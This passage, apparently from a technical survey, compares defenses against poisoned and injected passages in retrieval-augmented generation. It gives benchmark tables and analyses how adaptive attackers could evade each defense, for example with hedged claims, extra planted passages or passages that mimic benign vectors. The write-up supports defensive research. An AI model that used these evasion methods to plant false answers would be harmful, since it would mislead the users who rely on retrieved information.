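With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the differences between the two methods mean little. The difference between question types is much larger, with certificates for about 70% of multiple-choice questions and roughly a third of short-answer ones. No question has a certificate under ordinary RAG, because its single prompt contains every passage.

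The two open models lost little accuracy with the defense. Without it, Llama 2 scored 79%, 61% and 57% on the three tests, and Mistral scored 69% on RealtimeQA's short answers. GPT-3.5 lost more, falling from 65% to 56% on RealtimeQA's short answers. There are no GPT-3.5 results for the decoding method because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only one token per call, which made the method too expensive to run.

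In simulated attacks on the two open models, the malicious passage contained either a planted instruction or a false claim in the style of PoisonedRAG, repeated ten times. Without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) on short-answer questions was between 37% and 97%. RobustRAG reduced it to between 3% and 15% and kept accuracy close to its level without an attack. The target statements never appeared in the biographies.

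Accuracy under attack was much higher than certified accuracy. Mistral with keyword aggregation answered 62% to 64% of Natural Questions correctly under attack, but only 26% had a certificate. Some of the correctly answered questions without a certificate may be safe even though the proof cannot establish it, and others may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried. These figures don't show how many are in each group.

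A system that ignores its passages is a useful baseline because no malicious passage can affect it, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. With Mistral, this baseline scores 30% on Natural Questions, slightly more than the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG can certify. On RealtimeQA's short answers, it scores 8%, compared with RobustRAG's certified 38% and 37%. The certificate is therefore most useful where the model can't answer correctly without the passages. Even on Natural Questions, RobustRAG is roughly twice as accurate as the baseline when there is no attack.

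For biographies, GPT-3.5 scored each response from 0 to 100 against a reference written by GPT-4. Mistral averaged 78 with ordinary RAG and 59 without retrieval. With η = 4, decoding aggregation averaged 63 and had a certified minimum of 51. That minimum is below the average without retrieval, so an operator who cared only about the worst case would have done better to turn retrieval off.

With Mistral, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Using ten passages increases the delay less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage and the calls can run in parallel. Zhou and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown for keyword aggregation, which made 11 model calls per question and took 11 to 12 times as long. Their tests may have run the calls one after another.

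### Group size, number of passages and edited pages

Larger groups let the model combine related passages but make each malicious passage more damaging. With ten passages and ω = 1, one malicious passage corrupts a tenth of the answers. With ω = 3 there are four groups, and it corrupts a quarter. With ω = 5 there are two groups, so only one is benign and its answer can lead by at most one vote.

A planted passage also moves every later passage down one place, which changes which passages fall into the groups below it. The program therefore has to check all ten positions that one malicious passage could take and keep the worst result. On RealtimeQA, raising ω from 1 to 3 eliminated the seven-point accuracy loss that Mistral had with decoding aggregation. Certified accuracy fell but stayed above zero.

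Retrieving more passages improved both accuracy and certified accuracy in tests with 2 to 20 passages. The gains were small above ten because lower-ranked passages add little new information. Increasing the number of malicious passages lowered both measures. Multiple-choice questions were the most resilient, with certified accuracy still above 50% when three of ten passages were malicious, but certified accuracy was zero when five were.

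All these results assume that the attacker adds passages and leaves the benign ones intact. An attacker who edits an existing Wikipedia page can instead replace one of the most useful passages. Xiang and colleagues computed certificates for this case too, with one malicious passage. Mistral's certified accuracy on multiple choice was 59%, down from 71% when the passage was added. On RealtimeQA short answers, it fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with decoding. On Natural Questions short answers, it fell from 26% to 20% with keywords and from 29% to 13% with decoding.

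### Tests on newer models

The three models in the original experiments were small or old even when the final paper appeared. Zhou and colleagues later ran keyword aggregation on newer models as a baseline for TrustRAG. The table shows their results under the PoisonedRAG attack, with one planted passage per question, and their accuracy without an attack.

| Model | Dataset | ASR: ordinary RAG / RobustRAG | Accuracy without an attack: no retrieval / ordinary RAG / RobustRAG |
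|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | Natural Questions | 51% / 9% | 70% / 69% / 57% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | HotpotQA | 68% / 27% | 57% / 78% / 54% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | MS MARCO | 43% / 9% | 70% / 82% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Natural Questions | 73% / 27% | 70% / 71% / 61% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | HotpotQA | 81% / 50% | 38% / 71% / 54% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | MS MARCO | 70% / 19% | 75% / 79% / 72% |
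| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 39% / 28% | 76% / 76% / 45% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 48% / 27% | 64% / 82% / 54% |
| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 24% / 22% | 80% / 81% / 56% |

RobustRAG did worse here than in its own paper, and worst with GPT-4o, the strongest model. On MS MARCO, it barely lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o, and it reduced accuracy by 25 points when there was no attack. Even under attack, GPT-4o was more accurate without RobustRAG, scoring 56% versus 39% on Natural Questions and 67% versus 50% on MS MARCO. GPT-4o was also more accurate with no retrieval than with RobustRAG on all three datasets. The no-retrieval comparison somewhat understates RobustRAG's value, since these datasets are old enough for GPT-4o to have learned many of the answers in training, and operators use RAG mainly for information that the model lacks.

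The settings may explain part of the difference. The attack tests used five passages, not ten. With five passages and RobustRAG's default thresholds, μ is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the filter keeps every keyword and a single malicious answer can always put "Tim Cook" on the list. If Zhou and colleagues kept those defaults, they in effect tested keyword aggregation without its filter. The HotpotQA figures also need some caution, because all three models have exactly the same accuracy with RobustRAG and two have the same success rate under attack.

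In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG as a baseline for their own aggregation method, which combines the passages' vectors. They used eight passages, which raises the effective threshold to two answers. With 20% of the passages poisoned, keyword aggregation lowered Mistral 7B's ASR from 46% to 9% on Natural Questions, from 18% to 12% on MS MARCO and from 48% to 24% on HotpotQA. With Vicuna 7B, also from 2023, the rates fell from 33–45% to 7–10%.

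RobustRAG's effect on accuracy without an attack depended on the model. On Natural Questions, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, while Vicuna's fell from 67% to 48%. Tan and colleagues also found that RobustRAG took 26 to 27 seconds per question, compared with about 6 for their own method.

Both papers measured success rates against existing attacks but did not compute certified accuracy, so whether newer models would improve the certificates is unclear. They might, because a model that reads each passage more reliably should give more consistent benign answers. But GPT-4o's results suggest that the keyword step can waste much of a strong model's ability.

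### What an adaptive attacker can still do

The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defense, so it needs no separate adaptive test. On a certified question, nothing the attacker writes can make the attack succeed as long as there are at most k' malicious passages. Repeating a name doesn't help because each keyword counts once per answer. Telling the model to ignore the other passages doesn't help either, because they are in different prompts.

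The attacker can still plant more passages. The limit k' applies to the retrieved passages, and PoisonedRAG's passages often filled nearly all of the top five. Xiang and colleagues argue that a small k' is realistic for web search because an attacker would have to get several websites into the top ten. The argument is weaker for a wiki or a company's shared folder, where one person can add many documents and nothing ranks them by reputation.

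Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of exceeding the limit with Llama 3.1. The table gives the ASR of PoisonedRAG against keyword aggregation.

| Poison fraction | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 57% | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| MS MARCO | 19% | 34% | 54% | 66% | 68% |

No method that relies only on agreement between passages can remain reliable once malicious passages outnumber the useful benign ones. A careful human reader with no other source would also be misled. Xiang and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the number of malicious passages during retrieval, before RobustRAG combines the rest.

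Attackers can also target uncertified questions, which make up 62% to 74% of the short-answer questions. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could run the certification program to find them. The low attack success rates in the original paper are weak evidence that these questions are safe, because the attackers in those tests did not adapt to isolation. When Zhao and colleagues ran their single-passage attack unchanged against a RobustRAG-style defense in October 2026, it succeeded on 43% of Natural Questions, 39% of HotpotQA and 20% of MS MARCO questions.

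### Questions that need several passages

Isolation also causes problems when there is no attacker. Answering "Which university did the head of the company behind ChatGPT attend?" may require one passage that links ChatGPT to OpenAI, a second that names Sam Altman as its chief executive, and a third that mentions his time at Stanford. A model given only one of them has to guess or decline to answer. The same separation would disrupt the rare attacks, such as those Dahal and Xiong built, in which a planted passage works only together with a benign one.

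Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. HotpotQA is a better test of this weakness, and its results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 17 to 28 points when there was no attack. Tan and colleagues found a drop of 11 points for Vicuna but a gain of two for Mistral. Some HotpotQA questions may not need several passages, and the keyword list can sometimes combine facts from separate answers.

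Larger groups help only if the passages that belong together are next to each other in the ranking. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simple ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but they did not test this. Each step would need its own certificate. If two steps each had a certified accuracy of 38%, and the two were independent, only about 14% of two-step questions would be certified at both steps.

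## Aggregating by contradiction, geometry and attention

RobustRAG's keyword step protects the answer by discarding most of the text, which preserves names but usually loses explanations and links between facts. Four later defenses limit the influence of malicious passages while letting the model use more than a list of words. Three look for passages that agree with one another and drop the rest. The fourth keeps every passage but stops them from affecting one another inside the model.

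### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, include several of RobustRAG's designers. They had web search in mind, where the order of the results already carries some information about quality. Their method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer the question from each passage separately. Drop any passage from which it replies that it does not know.
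2. Compare every pair of answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates how likely two statements are to contradict each other. Treat a pair as contradictory if the probability is at least 0.5.
3. Draw a graph with one point per passage and a line between any two passages whose answers contradict.
4. Find the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, choose the one whose members rank higher in the search results.
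5. Have the model answer the question again from the full text of the passages in that set.

In Shen and colleagues' example, two of five passages are malicious, and the graph has two largest sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. This could happen if passages 1 to 3 name Sam Altman, passage 4 names Tim Cook, and passage 5 supports Cook in vaguer words. The NLI model detects that passage 4 contradicts the first three and that passage 5 contradicts passage 3, but it misses the conflict between passage 5 and the first two. The method chooses {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. If the vague malicious passage had ranked third and the benign one fifth, the method would have chosen the set with the malicious one.

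### What the theorems assume

If the NLI model makes no errors and fewer than half of the passages are malicious, the chosen set is exactly the benign passages. They form a set of more than k/2 passages, and no set containing a malicious passage can include any of them.

Theorem 1 covers an NLI model that makes mistakes. Let m = k − k' be the number of benign passages. Let ε₁ be the chance of finding a contradiction between two benign answers, and ε₂ the chance of missing one between a benign and a malicious answer. The theorem requires

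k' ≤ k/5,  ε₁ < μ/m,  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some small constants μ (below 1/2) and δ (below 1), where e is about 2.718. The chance that a malicious passage enters the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With ten passages, two of them malicious, and μ = 1/4, the error limits are about 3% for ε₁ and at most 23% for ε₂. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues use is right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those benchmarks test a different task from comparing short answers, so the accuracy rates do not carry over directly, but they give little reason to expect errors below 3%.

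The theorem gives no usable number for small k, so Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs per setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Malicious passages almost never entered a largest set until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

The proof and the simulation both treat the NLI model's errors as independent, which is the weakest part of the argument. If the model misses each contradiction 20% of the time independently, the chance that it misses all nine between one malicious and nine benign answers is about one in two million. But if all nine benign answers are "Sam Altman", the model is classifying nearly the same pair nine times, and wording that causes one miss will probably cause all nine. The chance of missing them all is then close to 20%.

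The theorem also counts only relevant passages. On Natural Questions, 31% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer word for word. At that rate, about three passages in ten would count, and a fifth of three is less than one malicious passage. The guarantee covers only what the model reads, so the model can still answer wrongly from a set free of malicious passages.

### Results against RobustRAG

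The table shows accuracy with no attack, with one false passage in first place, and with one in tenth place. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the biographies have scores out of 100.

| Model | Task | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 56% / 56% / 42% | 46% / 44% / 44% | 60% / 57% / 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 67% / 59% / 64% | 60% / 58% / 59% | 66% / 64% / 66% |
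| Mistral 7B | Biographies | 73 / 64 / 46 | 59 / 56 / 57 | 74 / 67 / 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Biographies | 81 / 75 / 73 | 61 / 61 / 65 | 80 / 79 / 80 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack. Its lead is largest for biographies, where using a keyword list hurts performance most. On TriviaQA, the lead mostly disappears when the false passage ranks first, and both methods score 60% with GPT-4o-mini.

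In another test, Shen and colleagues corrupted the four lowest-ranked of ten passages with planted instructions. Accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. They had first replaced every passage that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that had it, so the benign passages agreed with each other far more than real search results do.

### Sampling when there are many passages

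Finding the largest set means checking up to 2ᵏ subsets, which takes milliseconds for 20 passages but is impossible for hundreds. The sampling version therefore draws 20 pairs of passages, gets one answer per pair, and builds the contradiction graph from those answers. It draws high-ranked passages more often. Each rank has 90% of the weight of the rank above, so among 50 passages the first has about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%.

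If malicious passages hold a share η of the weight, a group of two is clean with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1 this is 81%. The chance that fewer than half of the 20 groups are clean is then at most

exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) = 2.1%

Shen and colleagues conclude that the answer is robust with a probability of at least 97.9%, but that holds only if the contradiction step never fails when most groups are clean. In their test with planted instructions, a malicious passage in first place, which has about this weight, reached the final selection for 61% of RealtimeQA questions. This happens partly because many passages yield no answer and drop out, which raises the malicious passage's share of the rest. The model may also sometimes answer correctly from a mixed pair, so the pair passes as part of the majority.

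The selection included the malicious passage for 12% of questions at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 22% at rank 1 to 1% at rank 50. At rank 1, it was higher than RobustRAG's.

Another experiment shows how much of this protection comes from rank. Shen and colleagues reversed the NLI model's verdicts at random half of the time, which makes the contradiction test worthless. With the malicious passage at rank 25, accuracy was still 66%, compared with 68% for the working test. It was 65% instead of 72% at rank 50, and 42% instead of 54% at rank 1.

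### Search rank as a sign of reliability

ReliabilityRAG therefore depends on attackers finding it hard to reach the top of the results. That is plausible for a search engine with two decades of defenses against manipulation. But Shen and colleagues did not test this, because they chose the malicious passage's rank themselves. They also reordered Google's results with a reranker, so the ranks reflected relevance more than reputation.

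An ordinary embedding retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so malicious passages often rank near the top. A signal that an attacker cannot change by writing text would be better. Shen and colleagues suggest citation counts, author reputation and publication venue for academic collections, and their sampling version can use such scores as weights.

Their adaptive attacker instead targets the contradiction test with answers that name both the correct and the false option, since these rarely count as contradicting the correct one. With the malicious passage in first place, this raised that passage's share of final selections from 61% to 72%. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 55% to 58%, because a hedged claim also persuades the model less. The test covered only one model, one dataset and the sampling version. Even without an attacker, benign passages may contradict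 one another when a question has several defensible answers, and the defense then favors the best-ranked view.

### PRA-RAG: the center of most combinations

The method that Tan and colleagues designed, PRA-RAG, replaces the contradiction test with distances between vectors:

1. Retrieve k passages and list every combination of n of them. With the defaults of k = 8 and n = 3, there are 56.
2. Turn each passage into a vector, and join the vectors of each combination end to end.
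3. Find the combination that has more than half of all combinations within the smallest angle of it.
4. Average the vectors of its three passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and feed the average to the model in place of the text.

For models that accept only text, such as GPT-3.5, a Llama model first turns the average back into words.

The method requires most combinations of passages to be free of malicious ones, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be benign. Eight passages form 56 combinations of three. If one passage is malicious, 35 of these combinations are clean. If two are malicious, only 20 are clean, so the condition fails even though six of the eight passages are benign. With combinations of three, the method can never tolerate a malicious share much above a fifth of the passages.

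Tan and colleagues prove that, given a clean majority, an attack can turn the chosen combination's vector by at most three times a certain radius. The radius must be large enough to contain a majority of clean combinations even if every malicious one lies closer to the center, which at the default settings means containing 50 of the 56 combinations. The resulting bounds are loose, averaging 1.23 radians (70 degrees) for Mistral 7B and 1.74 radians (100 degrees) for Vicuna 7B under PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Vectors at right angles have a cosine similarity of zero, so a bound of 100 degrees hardly restricts what the model receives.

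The bound also guarantees nothing about the answer, unlike RobustRAG's certified accuracy, because a small turn might be enough to change "Altman" to "Cook". Guaranteeing that the chosen combination is clean requires the further assumption that every combination with a malicious passage lies outside the cluster of clean ones. According to the main text, the method doesn't need this strict separation, but according to the appendix, it does.

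The measured results are much better than the bounds. With Mistral and one malicious passage among eight, PRA-RAG had an ASR of 1% on Natural Questions, 1% on MS MARCO and 3% on HotpotQA, compared with 9%, 12% and 24% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG was less accurate under attack, at 62%, 63% and 37% versus 66%, 66% and 56%, but with Vicuna it was more accurate than RobustRAG on all three datasets. Its ASR also stayed at or below 3% with four malicious passages among twenty, where the majority condition fails.

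Choosing the right combination explains only part of this. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral the text of the three chosen passages instead of the averaged vector, the ASR was 9%, 4% and 11%. Averaging seems to blur the false claim along with the rest of the passages' content.

Tan and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who would try to make a malicious passage's vector resemble the benign ones, for example by copying a true passage and changing only the name. The attacker in their threat model already knows the retriever, and the vectors come from openly available models.

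### RAGSentinel: distance from a robust center

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also search for a majority in vector space, but they measure how each passage changes a model's internal state. They use a separate encoder for this, which the attacker is not supposed to know:

1. Run the encoder on the question alone, then on the question with each passage. The difference between the two internal states is that passage's shift.
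2. Keep only the dimensions that respond strongly, and cap unusually long shifts.
3. Subtract the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. What remains should reflect what each passage claims.
4. Find the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the remainders.
5. Score each passage by its angle from that point and from its nearest neighbors. Remove the outliers, and give the model at most half of the retrieved passages (rounded up), starting with the most central.

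The geometric median is useful because, like an ordinary median, a few extreme values cannot move it far. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 but a median of 3.

The certificate guarantees that the model receives only benign passages, half as many as were retrieved. It requires that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious, that the benign ones lie close together, and that each malicious one lies far from every benign one. Quan and colleagues write in the introduction that a false claim leaves a trace that rewriting cannot erase, but they acknowledge that the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

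The required separation is also very large. Subtracting the average in step 3 makes the remainders add up to zero, which leaves the benign group close to the origin, where angles are unstable. The theorem's conditions imply that the distance between the average malicious shift and the average benign shift must be more than k²/(k'(k − 2k')) times the distance between the two most different benign passages. That factor is 12.5 with one malicious passage among ten, and it is never below 8. Benign passages on real questions are unlikely to be so alike. The experiments measure attack success but not how often these conditions hold.

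The table shows results with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without an attack: ordinary / RobustRAG / RAGSentinel | ASR: ordinary / RobustRAG / RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 71% / 64% / 69% | 40% / 11% / 4% |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 73% / 57% / 68% | 60% / 30% / 9% |
| Mistral 7B | MS MARCO | 82% / 87% / 82% | 34% / 3% / 5% |
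| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Natural Questions | 78% / 67% / 71% | 38% / 6% / 3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | HotpotQA | 76% / 55% / 61% | 51% / 23% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | MS MARCO | 86% / 79% / 72% | 32% / 6% / 5% |

The low success rates are consistent across models, but Llama's accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points when there was no attack. The printed method may also differ from the code. In a worked example, two malicious passages score 3.96 and 3.92, although the formula cannot give more than 2.

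With Mistral, the ASR stayed below 14% when there were up to two malicious passages. When about four or more of the ten passages were malicious, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

Quan and colleagues tested three adaptive attackers that knew the whole method. Each chose, from 50 candidate passages, the one best suited to evading a single step. One attacker looked for a passage close to the benign center, another for a shift just short enough to escape the cap, and the third for a passage with only a weak signal in the responsive dimensions. On HotpotQA, the ASR rose from 8% to as much as 11%.

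These attackers guessed that the secret encoder was BGE-M3. They were probably right, since BGE-M3 is the defense's default encoder, and in that respect the test was harder than the paper claims. But they chose among ready-made passages, which is a much weaker attack than optimizing a passage against the encoder, and no attacker tried to evade all the steps together. Quan and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker can query the encoder directly.

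### SDAG: separating passages inside the model

A language model builds an internal representation of each token by attending to the tokens before it. In an ordinary RAG prompt, a passage's representation therefore depends on the passages that precede it. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) present Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), which removes this dependence, in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. Tokens in a passage can attend only to earlier tokens in the same passage and to the instructions. Tokens in the question and answer can still attend to all earlier tokens.

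SDAG resembles RobustRAG's isolation but takes a single model call, and the model can combine facts from several passages when it writes the answer. However, a malicious passage can still directly affect the answer, and SDAG has no certificate because nothing limits how strong that effect can be.

Dekel and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions per dataset, with PoisonedRAG passages placed directly among the results. The table gives accuracy and ASR for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RAGDefender is the similarity filter by Kim, Lee and Koo.

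| Malicious passages | Dataset | Standard attention | RAGDefender | SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Natural Questions | 33% / 41% | 28% / 33% | 37% / 17% |
| 1 of 5 | HotpotQA | 15% / 68% | 10% / 70% | 23% / 41% |
| 1 of 10 | Natural Questions | 35% / 36% | 35% / 18% | 37% / 10% |
| 1 of 10 | HotpotQA | 18% / 66% | 19% / 25% | 26% / 28% |
| 3 of 10 | Natural Questions | 20% / 55% | 38% / 20% | 20% / 43% |
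| 3 of 10 | HotpotQA | 7% / 82% | 21% / 38% | 10% / 67% |

SDAG works best against a single planted passage, which similarity filters struggle to find. It helps much less against three, because each malicious passage adds its own influence on the answer. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one malicious passage among ten, SDAG also cut the ASR from 29% to 7% on Natural Questions and from 52% to 19% on HotpotQA.

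Why SDAG works is less clear. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets malicious passages distort the representations of benign ones. But in their main single-passage test, the malicious passage came last, so the benign passages could not attend to it even without SDAG. The improvement there must have another cause. Perhaps the last passage gains influence by attending to the passages before it, and SDAG removes that advantage.

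They also varied how close the planted passage was to the benign ones in vector space. On Natural Questions with five passages, SDAG's ASR was 23% when the attacker chose the closest of five candidates and 15% when it chose the farthest. This is a concern for PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel too, since the passages hardest to separate by distance may also be the most persuasive.

Two further attackers adapted their text, one after reading the benign passages and the other after seeing SDAG's answer. SDAG still had higher accuracy and a lower ASR than standard attention against both, but this doesn't show that the remaining risk is small. An adaptive attacker only needs a more convincing passage or more passages, because SDAG has no contradiction test, encoder or majority to defeat.

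SDAG also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until Dekel and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model to work with the new attention pattern. Operators need control over the model's attention to use SDAG, so they can't use it with models available only through a company's interface.

### Cost in model calls

The table counts calls to the model that writes the answer, for ten passages unless it says otherwise.

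| Defense | Model calls | Other work per question |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | 11 | Counting keywords |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | Up to 45 contradiction tests |
| ReliabilityRAG, sampling from 50 passages | 21 | Up to 190 contradiction tests |
| PRA-RAG | 1 | Comparing 120 combinations of three |
| RAGSentinel | 1 | 11 encoder runs |
| SDAG | 1 | None |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the delay. ReliabilityRAG can generate its separate answers in one batch, and with Mistral it took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. Sampling from 50 passages took 1.32 seconds instead of 0.25. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the separate answers, though subtler attacks might then get through.

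RAGSentinel took 0.99 seconds on Natural Questions, about twice as long as ordinary RAG and a third as long as RobustRAG. PRA-RAG makes only one call, but the number of combinations it checks grows quickly with the number of passages. Tan and colleagues measured 6 seconds per question with 8 passages, 18 with 12 and 68 with 16. Checking only 200 random combinations cut the time for 16 passages to 11 seconds and barely changed the measured results, but it weakens the proof because a random sample can miss the combinations that determine the radius.

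## Detecting conflicts between passages and with the model's own knowledge

The defenses in the previous two sections limit how much each passage can contribute to the answer. The defenses in this section let the model read the passages in full and look for disagreement, either between two passages or between a passage and what the model learned in training. For example, if the question is who runs OpenAI, and one passage names Tim Cook while another names Sam Altman, a model trained on recent text can often answer "Sam Altman" without using either passage. An attacker who controls all five retrieved passages still cannot change what the model learned in training.

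### Discern-and-Answer: classifying passages as true or false

Discern-and-Answer (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is an early defense of this kind. It adds a discriminator, a classifier that separates accurate passages from those that contradict the facts, and the model uses the classifier's output when it answers.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan et al., 2024) tested the discriminator as a baseline for its own detector. The discriminator caught about 80% of attacks on the three main datasets and wrongly flagged 10% to 11% of clean cases. Another text classifier, based on RoBERTa, caught 95% to 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of clean cases. However, a passage naming Tim Cook can look the same as one naming Sam Altman, so a classifier that lacks the fact can only react to style. Later methods therefore have the model first state its own knowledge.

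### Astute RAG: writing down what the model knows

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, treat the model's memory as an additional source. Their method works as follows:

1. Have the model write short passages about the question from memory. The default maximum is one, and the model may write none if it has no reliable information.
2. Add these to the retrieved passages, and label each passage as internal or external.
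3. Have the model group the passages that agree, separate the groups that conflict, and drop irrelevant passages. This step can run more than once.
4. Have the model propose an answer for each group and choose the most reliable one. It considers the sources, the number of supporting passages, and whether internal and external passages agree.

Suppose the retriever returns two passages naming Altman, one naming Cook and two about OpenAI's products. The passage the model writes from memory also names Altman, so three passages, drawn from both retrieval and memory, support Altman and one supports Cook. If all five retrieved passages name Cook, the result depends on how much weight the model gives its memory. No formula sets that weight, so Astute RAG cannot offer a certificate like RobustRAG's.

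### TrustRAG's second stage

TrustRAG's clustering stage removes near-copies but usually leaves a lone malicious passage in place. The second stage has to deal with that passage, and Zhou and colleagues built it along the same lines as Astute RAG:

1. *Internal knowledge.* Have the model write what it knows in fewer than 50 words, or state that it does not know.
2. *Consolidation.* Combine this text with the remaining passages and have the model keep what agrees. It discards passages that conflict, are irrelevant, or dictate an answer without giving any context.
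3. *Self-assessment.* Give the model the consolidated text and its own statement side by side, warn it that the first may be unreliable, and have it decide on an answer.

TrustRAG and Astute RAG each made three model calls in Zhou and colleagues' tests and took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

The self-assessment is not an independent check, because the model's own statement is already part of the consolidated text. One of the paper's worked examples asks how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. After clustering removed two malicious passages, the three that remained were useless (two were about pepper spray). The consolidated text therefore contained only the model's own statement, which was correct, that there were four seasons. In the last step, the model compared this text with its own knowledge, found that they agreed, and counted the agreement as evidence that the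 external information was reliable.

### InstructRAG: explaining the answer

InstructRAG (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) has a model explain how the retrieved passages lead to an answer before it answers a question. The model first writes such explanations for example questions, given their passages and correct answers. These explanations then serve as examples in the prompt or as training data. The tests below use the prompt version.

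The method teaches the model to connect an answer to its evidence, which is easy when a malicious passage states the false answer plainly. It has no separate step for eliciting what the model already knows.

### Results with one planted passage

Zhou and colleagues compared the three methods against PoisonedRAG with one planted passage per question. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

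| Model | Dataset | No defense | InstructRAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | HotpotQA | 68% | 59% | 24% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | Natural Questions | 51% | 40% | 10% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | MS MARCO | 43% | 36% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | HotpotQA | 81% | 41% | 16% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Natural Questions | 73% | 37% | 11% | 9% |
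| Llama 3.1 (8B) | MS MARCO | 70% | 33% | – | 11% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 48% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 39% | 39% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 24% | 35% | 13% | 8% |

The missing figure belongs to a row of results that exactly matches InstructRAG's row for HotpotQA, which is probably a copying error.

The two methods that use the model's own knowledge did much better than InstructRAG, which made GPT-4o more vulnerable on two datasets. InstructRAG's rationales do help with ordinary irrelevant text. Without an attack, InstructRAG raised Llama's accuracy from 71% to 83% on HotpotQA and from 79% to 89% on MS MARCO.

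With one planted passage, most differences between Astute RAG and TrustRAG were small for tests of 100 questions. With five, Astute RAG's attack success rate (ASR) for Mistral Nemo rose to between 46% and 61%, while TrustRAG's stayed between 1% and 4%. TrustRAG's clustering accounts for much of this gap. Without it, TrustRAG had an ASR of 39% to 56% with Llama.

Other researchers' results for TrustRAG vary widely. *DenialRAG* tested it with the same Llama model and one PoisonedRAG passage. The ASR fell only from 55% to 53% on HotpotQA and from 56% to 47% on Natural Questions, and it rose from 47% to 54% on MS MARCO. Astute RAG reduced the rates to between 21% and 28% in the same test. Implementation may explain part of the variation in TrustRAG's results, since *DenialRAG* describes its clustering and filtering but not its self-assessment.

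*Safe RAG by RAG* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking, using baseline results from an existing English benchmark. TrustRAG cut black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%, while Astute RAG and InstructRAG left it at 58% and 57%. On a Chinese benchmark covering politics, finance, technology, culture and military affairs, all four attacks succeeded slightly more often with each of the three defenses than with no defense, though TrustRAG's increase was only two or three points. Liang and colleagues were testing these methods as competitors to their own.

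*DenialRAG* (2026) tested five single-document attacks across six models and three datasets. Attack success rates still ranged from 17% to 87% with TrustRAG, 4% to 86% with Astute RAG and 4% to 92% with InstructRAG.

### What each part of TrustRAG contributes

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of TrustRAG one at a time. The table gives the ASR for Llama 3.1 with one planted passage.

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
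|---|---|---|---|
| Complete TrustRAG | 9% | 18% | 11% |
| Without clustering | 18% | 34% | 11% |
| Without self-assessment | 21% | 32% | 19% |
| Without internal knowledge | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Without conflict resolution | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| No defense | 73% | 81% | 70% |

The paper calls conflict resolution the most important component. But the attack results without it are identical to those for the clustering stage alone, so the version tested without conflict resolution apparently lacks the entire second stage.

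In the row without internal knowledge, comparing passages only with one another lowered the ASR from about 50% to about a third. Adding the model's internal knowledge lowered it to between 9% and 18%. It also improved accuracy when there was no attack, from 64% to 82% on Natural Questions and by 7 to 10 points on the other two datasets.

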